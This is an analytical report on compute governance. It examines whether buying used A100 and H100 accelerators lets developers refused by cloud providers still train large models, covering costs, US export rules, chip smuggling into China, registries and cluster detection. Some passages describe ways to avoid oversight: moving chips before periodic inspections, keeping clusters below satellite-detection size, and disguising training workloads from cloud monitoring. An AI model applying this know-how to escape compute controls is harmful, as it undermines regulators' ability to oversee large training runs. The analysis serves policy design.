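CoreWeave lists an A100 at about $2.70 an hour, according to the Czech web portal Volný (2026). At that price, renting 9,600 of them would cost $622,000 a day, and the total rent would reach the asking price for the lot after 96 days. At the $1.59 an hour that RunPod charged in September, that would take 163 days.

Renting A100s is an expensive way to get training compute, however. At $1.59 an hour, an A100 costs about $5 per H100-equivalent hour, while SemiAnalysis put the average rent of an H100 at about $2.80 in early 2026. The H100 price had risen 35% by October, according to figures in Asianet Newsable, which would make it about $3.78. The right alternative to compare with buying this lot is therefore renting about 3,000 H100s.

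The table includes installation and running costs and assumes the owner keeps the chips busy all the time. The lowest price comes from SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), which gives an average of 6.77 yuan an hour for 80-gigabyte A100s around Shanghai, or about $0.93 at 7.3 yuan to the dollar.

| Rented alternative | Price per chip-hour | Days of rent equal to $59.7 million | Days until owning is cheaper, lot at $59.7 million | Same, lot at $29 million |
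|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 A100s, CoreWeave list price | $2.70 | 96 | 118 | 62 |
| 9,600 A100s, RunPod | $1.59 | 163 | 221 | 116 |
| 9,600 A100s, eastern China | $0.93 | 279 | 461 | 242 |
| 3,000 H100s, early 2026 | $2.80 | 293 | 500 | 263 |
| 3,000 H100s, October 2026 | $3.78 | 217 | 322 | 169 |

A single run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 110 days on the A100s, so a developer who wants only that run would do better to rent. Renting H100s for it would cost $22 million to $30 million. Buying the lot of A100s at the asking price, installing it in three months and completing the run would cost about $78 million. A buyer who paid $29 million for the lot and later sold the racks for half of that would spend about $33 million net, close to the higher rental figure.

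Owning is cheaper than renting when the developer has enough work to keep the cluster busy for years. At the asking price, a cluster used constantly for three years costs its owner about $1.80 per H100-equivalent hour. It has to be in use about two thirds of the time to be cheaper than renting at $2.80, and half the time to be cheaper than renting at $3.78.

Renting 3,000 H100s for exactly four months may also be impossible. SemiAnalysis marked some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026, and Volný describes CoreWeave's capacity as practically full. A provider might insist on a one-year contract, which would cost $62 million at March's one-year price of $2.35 per GPU-hour. The run would use less than a third of the contracted time.

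### Changing one assumption at a time

The base case below is the 10²⁵ FLOP run at 35% utilization, with three months for installation and no allowance for breakdowns. Times in both columns start from the day the buyer pays for the racks.

| Change | Days until the run is finished | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $78 million |
| Utilization of 25% | 245 | $81 million |
| A tenth of the chips are bad, and the owner removes them | 243 | $81 million |
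| A tenth of the chips run at half speed, and nobody notices | 310 | $86 million |
| The network is missing | 290 | $96 million |
| Power arrives a year late | 565 | $81 million |
| Chip prices double | 200 | $138 million |

Bad chips are a modest problem if the owner finds them, but they are probably spread across many nodes. If a tenth of the modules are bad and scattered at random, only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the nodes have eight good ones. Technicians would have to move modules between nodes to assemble 1,080 good machines, which is listed in the table as an extra month. Leaving the slow chips in place is much worse, because they slow down all the others.

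An incomplete network is a realistic risk. Reports of the eBay listing mention network cards but no switches or cables between racks. The US government sold Cheyenne without its network cables, according to PC Gamer's *There's still time to bid on this decommissioned petaflop supercomputer*. Core 4's 240-chip cluster comes with at least 22 fast switches and 215 long splitter cables. Forty such clusters would have at least 880 switches and 8,600 of the cables, and a single network joining all 9,600 chips would need more. In DeepSeek's comparison, the full network for 10,000 A100s cost 21% as much as the servers. At 21% of the asking price, the network would cost about $13 million, if used switches have lost as much of their value as used A100s. The table adds three months to find and install everything.

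A much smaller network with one network card per node, like DeepSeek's, might cost only $2 million, but utilization would be lower. With no network at all, the lot would be 1,200 separate machines, and each would take more than 350 years to finish the run.

Doubling the price of chips adds the most to the cost, at $60 million. If only A100 prices rose, the buyer could switch to used H100s of the same total speed for $58 million to $91 million, so the full increase applies only if every chip doubles in price. Increases of that size do happen. The Chinese A100 server prices mentioned earlier roughly tripled within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*.

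Of the changes in the table, a delay in getting power affects the result most. It nearly triples the wait and adds $3 million for staff and storage, not counting interest or the falling value of the chips. The model is also worth less when it arrives, because by then a competitor could match it with a third of the compute, even at the slowest estimated rate of progress.

It is also one of the likelier problems. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reports that tenants had already leased more than 80% of the capacity under construction by the middle of the year. CBRE's *State of the Market* for the first half of 2026 puts the future capacity still available in the main US markets at under 1,500 megawatts, about six months of demand, and lists power and delivery times as the most decisive factors in choosing a site. This buyer needs only 7.8 megawatts,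 but a rack of four compute nodes can draw 26 kilowatts. In an older hall built for 10 kilowatts per rack, the buyer would have to spread the nodes over at least twice as many racks. Anyone considering such a lot should have a signed power agreement before paying for the chips.

### The $1 million buyer

With $1 million, a buyer could spend about $850,000 on 25 working nodes containing a total of 200 40-gigabyte A100s, at $4,250 per chip. The nodes would draw up to 163 kilowatts. At the same rates as before, three months of space would cost $96,000 and the electricity $30,000. The remaining $24,000 or so would have to cover a simple network with one switch, spare parts and moving the nodes. This budget leaves nothing for salaries, so the buyer needs an engineer already on the payroll.

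At 35% utilization, which is easier to reach with 200 chips than with 9,600, the largest run this cluster can finish in 90 days is:

200 × 312 trillion × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about as much compute as Trinity Mini used, three times as much as EngGPT2 and ten times as much as the fine-tuning stage of INTELLECT-3. The result could range from 0.8 to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on the price of the nodes and on utilization (25% to 45%). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost a year and a half.

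V100s don't improve on this. Core 4 Solutions' *AI Computing* 80x Nvidia V100 32GB SXM2 GPUs + 200GB Switch* offers a rack of 80 for $105,000, and the buyer could afford about seven racks after paying for space and power. Their 560 chips have a slightly higher combined peak than the 200 A100s, but at 20% utilization they would complete only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, and their software support is running out. For the same amount of training, V100s use about five times as much electricity as B200s. The seller claims that the rack costs about 50% less to run than a B200, which may be true of some comparison between whole machines.

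The same $1 million would rent enough H100s for a run of 3.3 to 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, two to three times what the owned cluster can do. Each 90-day run after the first costs the owner about $125,000 in space and power, against $380,000 to $510,000 for the same work in the cloud, so owning becomes cheaper only during the third or fourth run. A laboratory with a free room and spare power would break even sooner.

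## Checks on who buys used accelerators

An American company can sell 25 used A100 servers to another American company without government permission. It needs an export licence to ship the same servers to China, and since November 2026 it has also needed one for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil. US controls on used accelerators depend mainly on where the chips are going and where the buyer is headquartered. They do little to stop a domestic buyer that cloud companies have refused for other reasons.

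### Sales inside the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These can require a licence for an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer to a new user within a foreign country. A sale between two companies in the US does not count as any of these if the chips stay in the country.

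BIS forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, transport or finance a covered item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. An American reseller who hears that a customer means to forward A100s to a Chinese company can't go ahead with the sale, even if the delivery address is in Texas. Separate sanctions laws forbid Americans to do business with anyone on the Treasury's blocked list.

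None of this requires a reseller to ask what a domestic customer plans to train. The seller of an $850,000 lot will usually know who is paying, since the money comes through a bank. But there is no official list where the seller could check whether a cloud company had closed the buyer's account because the buyer's work looked dangerous.

### Exports and later owners

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 has a TPP of 624 × 8, or 4,992, and an H100 has about 15,800. The main control on data-center chips starts at 4,800, so it narrowly covers the A100. It doesn't cover the V100, which has a TPP of only 2,000, though embargoes and the Entity List still apply to it.

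Well before the latest changes, sellers needed a licence to send A100s and H100s to China or Macau, or to companies headquartered there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In January, BIS (2026) relaxed its policy for China and Macau and began to review applications case by case for certain chips with a TPP under 21,000. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, so these decisions are weak evidence of how BIS would treat a small reseller with a few racks of A100s.

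A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant, according to BIS (2026), to stop restricted customers from using American chips remotely through data centers in other countries. Under its main test, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). TechCrunch converts this to about 750 H100s (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). It is also about 2,400 A100s, almost five times as many as the cluster for a 10²⁴ FLOP run.

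The rule also added licence requirements for chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a US licence to sell its old H100s, even to a buyer in Malaysia. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

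| Sale of used A100s or H100s | US licence |
|---|---|
| Between US companies, chips stay in the US | Generally none |
| To China or Macau, or to a company with headquarters there | Required, with case-by-case review for shipments to China or Macau |
| To or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Required, unless the buyer has US headquarters and the seller reports the sale |
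| To the United Arab Emirates | Required, except for preapproved organisations |
| To a data center abroad above the 12 million TPP limit for restricted customers | Required |
| To most US allies, for other uses | Generally none |

Abroad, the duty extends to a chip's second owner. Morrison Foerster notes that the data-center control applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. Each seller must also warn the recipient that changing to a restricted use later will need approval, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS expects the seller to keep records of how the data center checks its own customers and who owns those customers. If the data center won't provide this information, the seller must resolve the problem before going ahead.

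These requirements are new and may change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centers that were already serving restricted customers have until mid-February to obtain a licence.

Checking names against a list protects a seller only if the list is up to date. BIS put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that officials suspected of smuggling, on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, so a seller who checked the list in October would not have found the company. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite.

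### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

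The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether anyone has diverted them. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as first exports. Under that wording, a used H100 that one German company sells to another could need the mechanism, but one sold within the US would not.

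The check could be a facility inspection, a company statement or a signal from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice to prevent similar evasion.

A "ping" can establish roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

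In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. The company would now find it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its newest chips. But someone who buys used chips from one of those neoclouds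 may have no contract with Nvidia.

Congress is also considering the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines from successful export cases, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needs the House's approval. Rewards could suit the second-hand trade better than tracking does, because brokers, shippers and technicians see the chips whatever their age.

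### How many chips reached China

China provides the best evidence of what happens when sellers have to refuse a whole country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the AI computing power there.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it collected indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

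The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It added chips that buyers obtained without a vendor and arrived at 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that journalists and investigators find about a quarter of it. Before any allowance for false claims, the alleged 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if they find 80%, or 2.8 million if they find 10%. Half of the alleged total comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in servers. They allege that most of the servers went to China but specify only $510 million worth.

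Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, which makes the combined range narrower than either. This is justified only if their errors are independent, but five cases appear in both, so the low end of 290,000 may be a little too high. Still, a ChinaTalk analyst's earlier estimate of 452,000 is of similar magnitude, and all these figures are far too large for a few isolated frauds to explain.

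Most of the smuggled chips were probably new. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of those smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips. If the rest of the 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, that would be about 29,000 A100s. Many of these were presumably used or leftover stock, because most of Nvidia's A100 sales came before 2024.

There is less information about used chips specifically. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* relayed a Digitimes report that Chinese companies were taking used A100s and H100s apart and rebuilding them into cheap inference systems. The article doesn't give the number of chips. The demand arose partly because the Chinese government had discouraged purchases of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Even well-resourced Chinese AI companies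 mostly wanted the old chips for inference.

### What the Chinese price premium shows

Used A100s cost far more in China than in the US, judging by asking prices. SMM's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* describes two servers offered in autumn 2026 for 1.16 million yuan each, or 145,000 yuan per GPU. Each had eight 80-gigabyte A100s, a terabyte of memory and two network cards, with no warranty once the machine had passed testing. In September, eight modules without the rest of the server had cost 870,000 yuan, or about 109,000 yuan per GPU.

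| Used 80-gigabyte A100 | China, at 7.3 yuan to the dollar | US estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU without the rest of the server | $14,900 | $7,000–9,500 | 1.6–2.1 |
| GPU with its share of a server | $19,900 | $6,500–11,000 | 1.8–3.1 |

At the higher Chinese price, the 510 A100s for a 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost $10.1 million, compared with $3.3 million to $5.6 million in the US. Being refused by US sellers would add $4.5 million to $6.8 million to the cost of the run, but wouldn't prevent it.

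Newer chips seem to carry a similar premium. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two cases where it gives both prices, buyers paid about 1.3 and 2.1 times as much.

US controls probably don't account for the whole price difference. The Chinese figures are asking prices for a handful of machines, and taxes and transport costs differ between the countries. In June, A100 servers in China had sold for up to $82,000, about half the autumn quote of $159,000, although some of the servers sold in June may have had less memory.

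An A100 rented for about $0.93 an hour around Shanghai in October, whereas RunPod charged $1.59 in September. One would expect Chinese rents to be the higher of the two if export controls had made A100 computing scarce in China. At the Shanghai rate, an owner who paid $19,900 for an A100 there would need almost two and a half years of constant rental to recover the price, even with free electricity. In the US, an owner who paid $8,750 would need less than eight months at RunPod's rate. Perhaps the Chinese sellers were asking too much, or some buyers will pay extra to have the machines on their own premises. The premium of 1.6 to 3 times is therefore best treated as a high estimate of what export controls add to the price.

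### Why a small group may fare differently

Unlike a Chinese company, a US or European group that cloud companies refuse to serve can buy A100s without bringing them across a controlled border. If no sanction or court order applies to the group, buying them at home may be lawful, and it would then pay the ordinary price. It also needs far fewer chips than a Chinese company. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, about the size of the $1 million cluster, and another described a single order of 2,000.

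In other respects the Chinese example probably makes buying look easier than it would be for a small group. Thousands of companies in China want these chips, so vendors can make a living from finding and testing them. The authorities there don't treat the resale as a crime, and buyers can install the machines openly, hire staff and ask the vendor for repairs. If American or European authorities were trying to stop a particular group, they could name it in warnings to sellers, landlords and electricity companies. A vendor who supplied the group would then risk prosecution for one customer's business.

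A seized shipment also does more harm to a small group than to a large market. If customs officers seize one shipment in five, a country's companies lose a fifth of their chips and pay more for the rest, while a group with enough money for only one cluster could lose its whole project. The Chinese figures therefore show that controls on sellers can't keep a large, well-funded group of buyers from obtaining chips, but they are much weaker evidence about whether controls can stop a group of ten people with $3 million.

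Checks at the first sale can fail even when the seller is careful. A Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. Resellers of used servers usually lack the staff and leverage to carry out such an inspection.

### Registries and the draft treaty

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of each accelerator. The buyer and seller would both report each sale. Inspectors could then compare the chips at a site with the registry and trace any missing chip to its last registered owner. Unlike a screening rule for sellers, a registry would let the authorities notice when one buyer accumulates chips through many small purchases.

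Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures for detecting illegal trade in chips. Some governments may introduce partial registries on their own. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

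The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 would have governments locate existing chips, starting with the largest clusters, and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have access to the machines and would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to help check what the chips were doing. If they could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the hardware off and let inspectors verify that it stayed off. Because any site with more than about 50 A100s would need monitoring, ordinary resale could continue only in small quantities or between monitored sites.

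Some proposals set limits by computing speed instead of chip count. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Aguirre above 10¹⁸. At 16-bit precision, these limits correspond to about 320 and 3,200 A100s, so a cluster of 510 A100s would need a licence only under the first proposal.

Old chips are hard to cover under any of these schemes because their makers have already sold them. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could therefore track every new chip from the factory. If governments started a registry in 2027, they could record new chips this way but would have to find every existing A100 separately.

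Adding technical controls afterwards is also hard. Many older chips lack the protected keys or other security features that a trustworthy location check needs. Even where new firmware could add a check, a working chip would keep running without it. Nvidia could require the check for future driver updates, but an owner can often do without those for years. Koopmanschap and Barten think that external measurements of power and network traffic might work for chips without built-in security, but say it is an open question whether these would cover every case. Taking these measurements requires knowing where the chips are.

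Most H100s have not yet reached the second-hand market, so governments have some time to set up a registry. If the current owners had to register these chips before selling them, the registry could cover most of the H100s that come up for sale around 2030. It would be too late for the V100s and A100s that have already changed hands.

### Finding clusters that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if developers needed less and less compute to build a dangerous model, the search for hidden data centers would fail first. Inspectors can watch a known chip however low the legal limit is, but a building that houses a smaller cluster looks more like an ordinary one.

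| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centers. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

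Electricity records have a similar weakness. Steady power use day and night distinguishes a data center from most offices, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers worldwide use more than 100 kilowatts, while millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much.

Sales records, building permits and informants can help find smaller sites. By matching documents with satellite images, Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15% of the world's AI computing power. It has traced more than three quarters to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, about a million H100-equivalents would remain unaccounted for. Much of that probably belongs to lawful companies that have had no reason to announce what they own. If owners deliberately hid their machines, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule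 out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A cluster of older chips is easier to detect than a newer cluster with the same computing power because it uses more electricity. Ten megawatts can supply roughly 10,000 H100s, or the 9,600 A100s in the eBay lot, which together are only as fast as 3,000 H100s. But this helps only with large clusters. About 5,100 A100s could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in six months while drawing about 4 megawatts, which is below the size at which satellite detection has worked reliably. Purchase records are therefore likely to be more useful than satellite images for detecting clusters of used chips.

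### Cost, privacy and lawful buyers

Paperwork alone shouldn't be very expensive. If the earlier middle guesses are right, about 60,000 used A100s, H100s and H200s reach open sale each year, enough to fill 7,500 eight-GPU servers. If reporting a transfer cost $500 per server, the total would be under $4 million a year. A server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s costs $24,000 to $48,000, so reporting would add 1–2% to its price.

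Inspections would be a heavier burden for small owners. If a visit costs $5,000, that is 10–20% of the value of a laboratory's single A100 server, but only about 0.2–0.3% of the value of a 64-server cluster. This is a good argument for exempting the smallest owners from inspection while still asking them to report sales. Exempting owners of fewer than 50 A100s would spare almost every university laboratory with a few servers, but anyone attempting a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a reasonable time would still be subject to inspection.

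Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete registry would show thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services where the world's accelerators are. A ping reveals little beyond a rough location, but inspectors inside a data center could learn about a company's models or its customers' data. Owners who bought their own machines to keep medical records or trade secrets away from other companies would have particular reason to object. The authorities could reduce the risk by keeping exact addresses in national registries and sharing only totals, though other countries would then find it harder to check the figures.

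Stricter rules could also reduce the supply of used chips to lawful buyers. A company with 2,000 old A100s can sell them to one familiar cloud company, send them to a recycler, or divide them among 50 small firms and universities. If the company could be liable for what each buyer does, selling to many small buyers becomes its least attractive option, and firms priced out of new chips unintentionally lose a supplier. Governments could limit this harm by protecting sellers from liability once they have reported the sale and checked the buyer against an official list. The authorities would then have to keep the list current, which they failed to do with Megaspeed.

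## Judging how much a cloud refusal still costs

For a run of 10²³ FLOP, a refusal by every cloud company is mostly an inconvenience, because seven used A100 servers can do the work. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it probably delays the developer by six months to a year and makes the run cost up to $3.7 million more than renting would. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would stop almost any small buyer. However, refusal by every company is rare, and a customer that only one provider has turned away can usually rent from another.

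### What a cloud company can see and stop

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers claim about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. The companies already hold much of the information they need to do this. Billing records show which chips a customer rents, how many and for how long, and a customer can hardly falsify these details, even under a false name. Providers also collect data on power use and network traffic, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise a training run by changing these patterns, but that would make the run slower and more expensive.

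Heim and colleagues cite a test in which software used such data to distinguish AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, and customers' workloads would be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate could result in too many false reports to regulators.

Later proposals would require cloud providers to use these abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make providers deny large amounts of compute to anyone whose identity they have not verified. Under *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), providers would report each customer's total FLOP to BIS twice a year. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that identity checks conflict with privacy rules.

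Heim and colleagues consider much larger runs than the three targets here. They estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach their threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though the H100's datasheet speed implies about 38,000 at their assumed utilization of 34%. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 370 H100s for three months at 35% utilization, so a provider looking for customers with tens of thousands of chips would not notice it. A provider is more likely to refuse a run of this size because of who the customer is, for example because of a sanctions list or a police warning.

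Heim and colleagues are much less confident about developers who own their hardware. When the developer also runs the data center, nobody independent can check its reports. They suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes, mainly for large technology companies. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required owners to report any cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 320,000 A100s at 16-bit precision, and the 9,600 in the eBay listing are 3% of that threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that cloud records do not cover machines on a developer's own premises.

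### The argument that a refusal no longer matters

Someone who thinks that used chips have made cloud refusals ineffective has to defend five premises:

1. The training run is small enough for a cluster that one organisation can operate.
2. Enough old chips are for sale.
3. The buyer can pay for them.
4. The buyer can turn the parts into a cluster that trains a model.
5. No seller refuses.

If all five conditions are true, the buyer can complete the run without a cloud. The refusal then doesn't prevent the run, provided the buyer can tolerate the extra time and money.

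The table lists a judgement on each premise, assuming every cloud has refused the buyer. To finish in about six months at 40% utilization, the three runs need roughly 51, 510 and 5,100 A100s. Bought in working nodes, the 40-gigabyte version would cost up to $0.3 million, $3.1 million and $31 million.

| Buyer and run | Small enough? | Enough chips for sale? | Can the buyer pay? | Can it build a working cluster? | Will sellers deal with it? | Effect of the refusal |
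|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced-out firm, 10²³ | Yes: 7 nodes | Yes: a small lot | Yes | Yes, with one good engineer | Yes: an ordinary sale | Small |
| Priced-out firm, 10²⁴ | Yes: 64 nodes | Probably: one good lot | Doubtful: space and power cost extra | Probably, though utilization may be low | Yes | Moderate |
| Priced-out firm, 10²⁵ | Barely: 640 nodes | Doubtful: more than one buyer's likely share of a year's supply | No | Doubtful: needs a team like DeepSeek's | Probably | Stops the run |
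| Suspended firm, 10²³ | Yes, unless the model is due within months | Yes | Yes: not much more than renting | Yes, after changes to its code | Yes: no official list records the dispute | Small, apart from the delay |
| Suspended firm, 10²⁴ | Yes, if it can wait most of a year | Probably | Probably: it had planned to spend over $2 million on rent | Probably: it has engineers, but may need hardware staff | Probably, though a landlord may ask about the dispute | Moderate |
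| Suspended firm, 10²⁵ | Doubtful: the model would be a year or more late | Doubtful | Doubtful: roughly twice the rent or more | Doubtful | Probably | Stops the run in most cases |
| Refused group, 10²³ | Yes: it may also accept a slow run | Yes | Probably | Probably, with one or two skilled people | Yes at home, unless a sanction or court order names it | Small |
| Refused group, 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably | Doubtful without rich backers | Doubtful: few engineers may want the job | Doubtful: a landlord can also refuse | Large |
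| Refused group, 10²⁵ | Barely | Doubtful | No, unless a state pays | No | Doubtful: so large an order invites questions | Stops the run |

The premise that a group could build a working cluster from used chips has the least evidence. DeepSeek trained on A100s that it had bought new, and Cao and colleagues used second-hand chips only for inference. Nobody has published an account of a large training run on used accelerators. The cluster would probably work, since used A100s are the same chips as new ones, but a group attempting it would have no earlier report of problems to learn from.

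If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. The premises are not fully independent, because buying a complete lot with its switches solves part of the supply problem and part of the engineering problem. But at 10²⁴ FLOP, a group refused by cloud providers has trouble with money, staff and sellers at the same time. Chinese companies have bought large numbers of chips despite export controls, but they had many vendors to help them.

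### Delay, cost, size and exposure

The figures below are rough estimates of what a refusal costs someone who buys used A100s instead. They assume that the rented cluster would have finished in three months and that both clusters reach 35% utilization. The rental cost is calculated at both $2.74 an hour, the H100 price in transactions, and $3.53 an hour, the median advertised price in mid-October. Both prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

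| Estimate | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 4–7 months | 6–12 months | 12–28 months |
| Cost of renting | $0.22–0.28 million | $2.2–2.8 million | $22–28 million |
| Cost of owning, before resale | $0.26–0.46 million | $2.9–5.9 million | $48–78 million |
| Added cost | Up to $0.24 million | $0.1–3.7 million | $20–56 million |
| Others who could notice or refuse | 3–6 | 6–15 | 15–40 |

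Finding, installing and testing the machines might take one to three months for seven servers, three to eight for 64, and nine to 24 for 640. The slower training run adds another three or four months, which is at least half of the total delay with seven servers (10²³ FLOP) but a quarter or less with 640 (10²⁵ FLOP).

The cost of owning includes the network, transport, space and electricity, plus staff for the two larger runs. The figures for 10²⁵ FLOP come from the worked example with 9,600 chips. Selling the machines afterwards would recover part of the cost. At half the purchase price, the owner of the 10²⁴ FLOP cluster would get back $0.8 million to $1.5 million, which could make owning as cheap as renting. A group refused by cloud providers might pay more if sellers charged it extra for the risk.

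A refusal also limits the size of the training run. A well-funded lawful buyer who collected 4,000 A100s in a year could complete about 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. With 2,000 H100s instead, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and with both sets of chips, 1.8 × 10²⁵. A group that could get only 300 to 1,000 A100s would reach 0.5 to 1.7 × 10²⁴. Renting has no comparable limit for a customer with enough money. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 30 times the largest of these totals, so a refusal by every cloud provider would still keep a smaller actor from training a model at the frontier.

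Exposure is harder to measure. A cloud customer deals mainly with one company, which can see much of what the customer does and can stop it at any time. An owner deals with sellers, a bank, a transport firm, an electricity company, its own technicians and perhaps a landlord. All of them except the technicians see very little. The seller loses control once it delivers the chips, while the landlord and the electricity company keep some. More people might therefore warn the authorities about an owned cluster, but no single company can shut it down within minutes.

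### When a cutoff interrupts a run

Because replacement hardware takes months to buy and install, the cost of an interruption depends mostly on what the developer prepared beforehand.

Suppose a firm is halfway through a three-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP on about 370 rented H100s when the provider closes its account. The table gives rough estimates of how much later than planned the firm would finish, not counting time spent adapting its software.

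| What the firm has when the account closes | Delay |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint stored elsewhere and an account with a second cloud | Up to 4 weeks |
| A checkpoint stored elsewhere and a working cluster of 510 A100s | About 2 months |
| A checkpoint stored elsewhere and a working cluster of 200 A100s | About 7 months |
| A checkpoint stored elsewhere but no chips | 5–10 months |
| No checkpoint it can reach and no chips | 8–13 months |

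The last two rows assume that the firm then buys 510 A100s. In practice it would first try another cloud.

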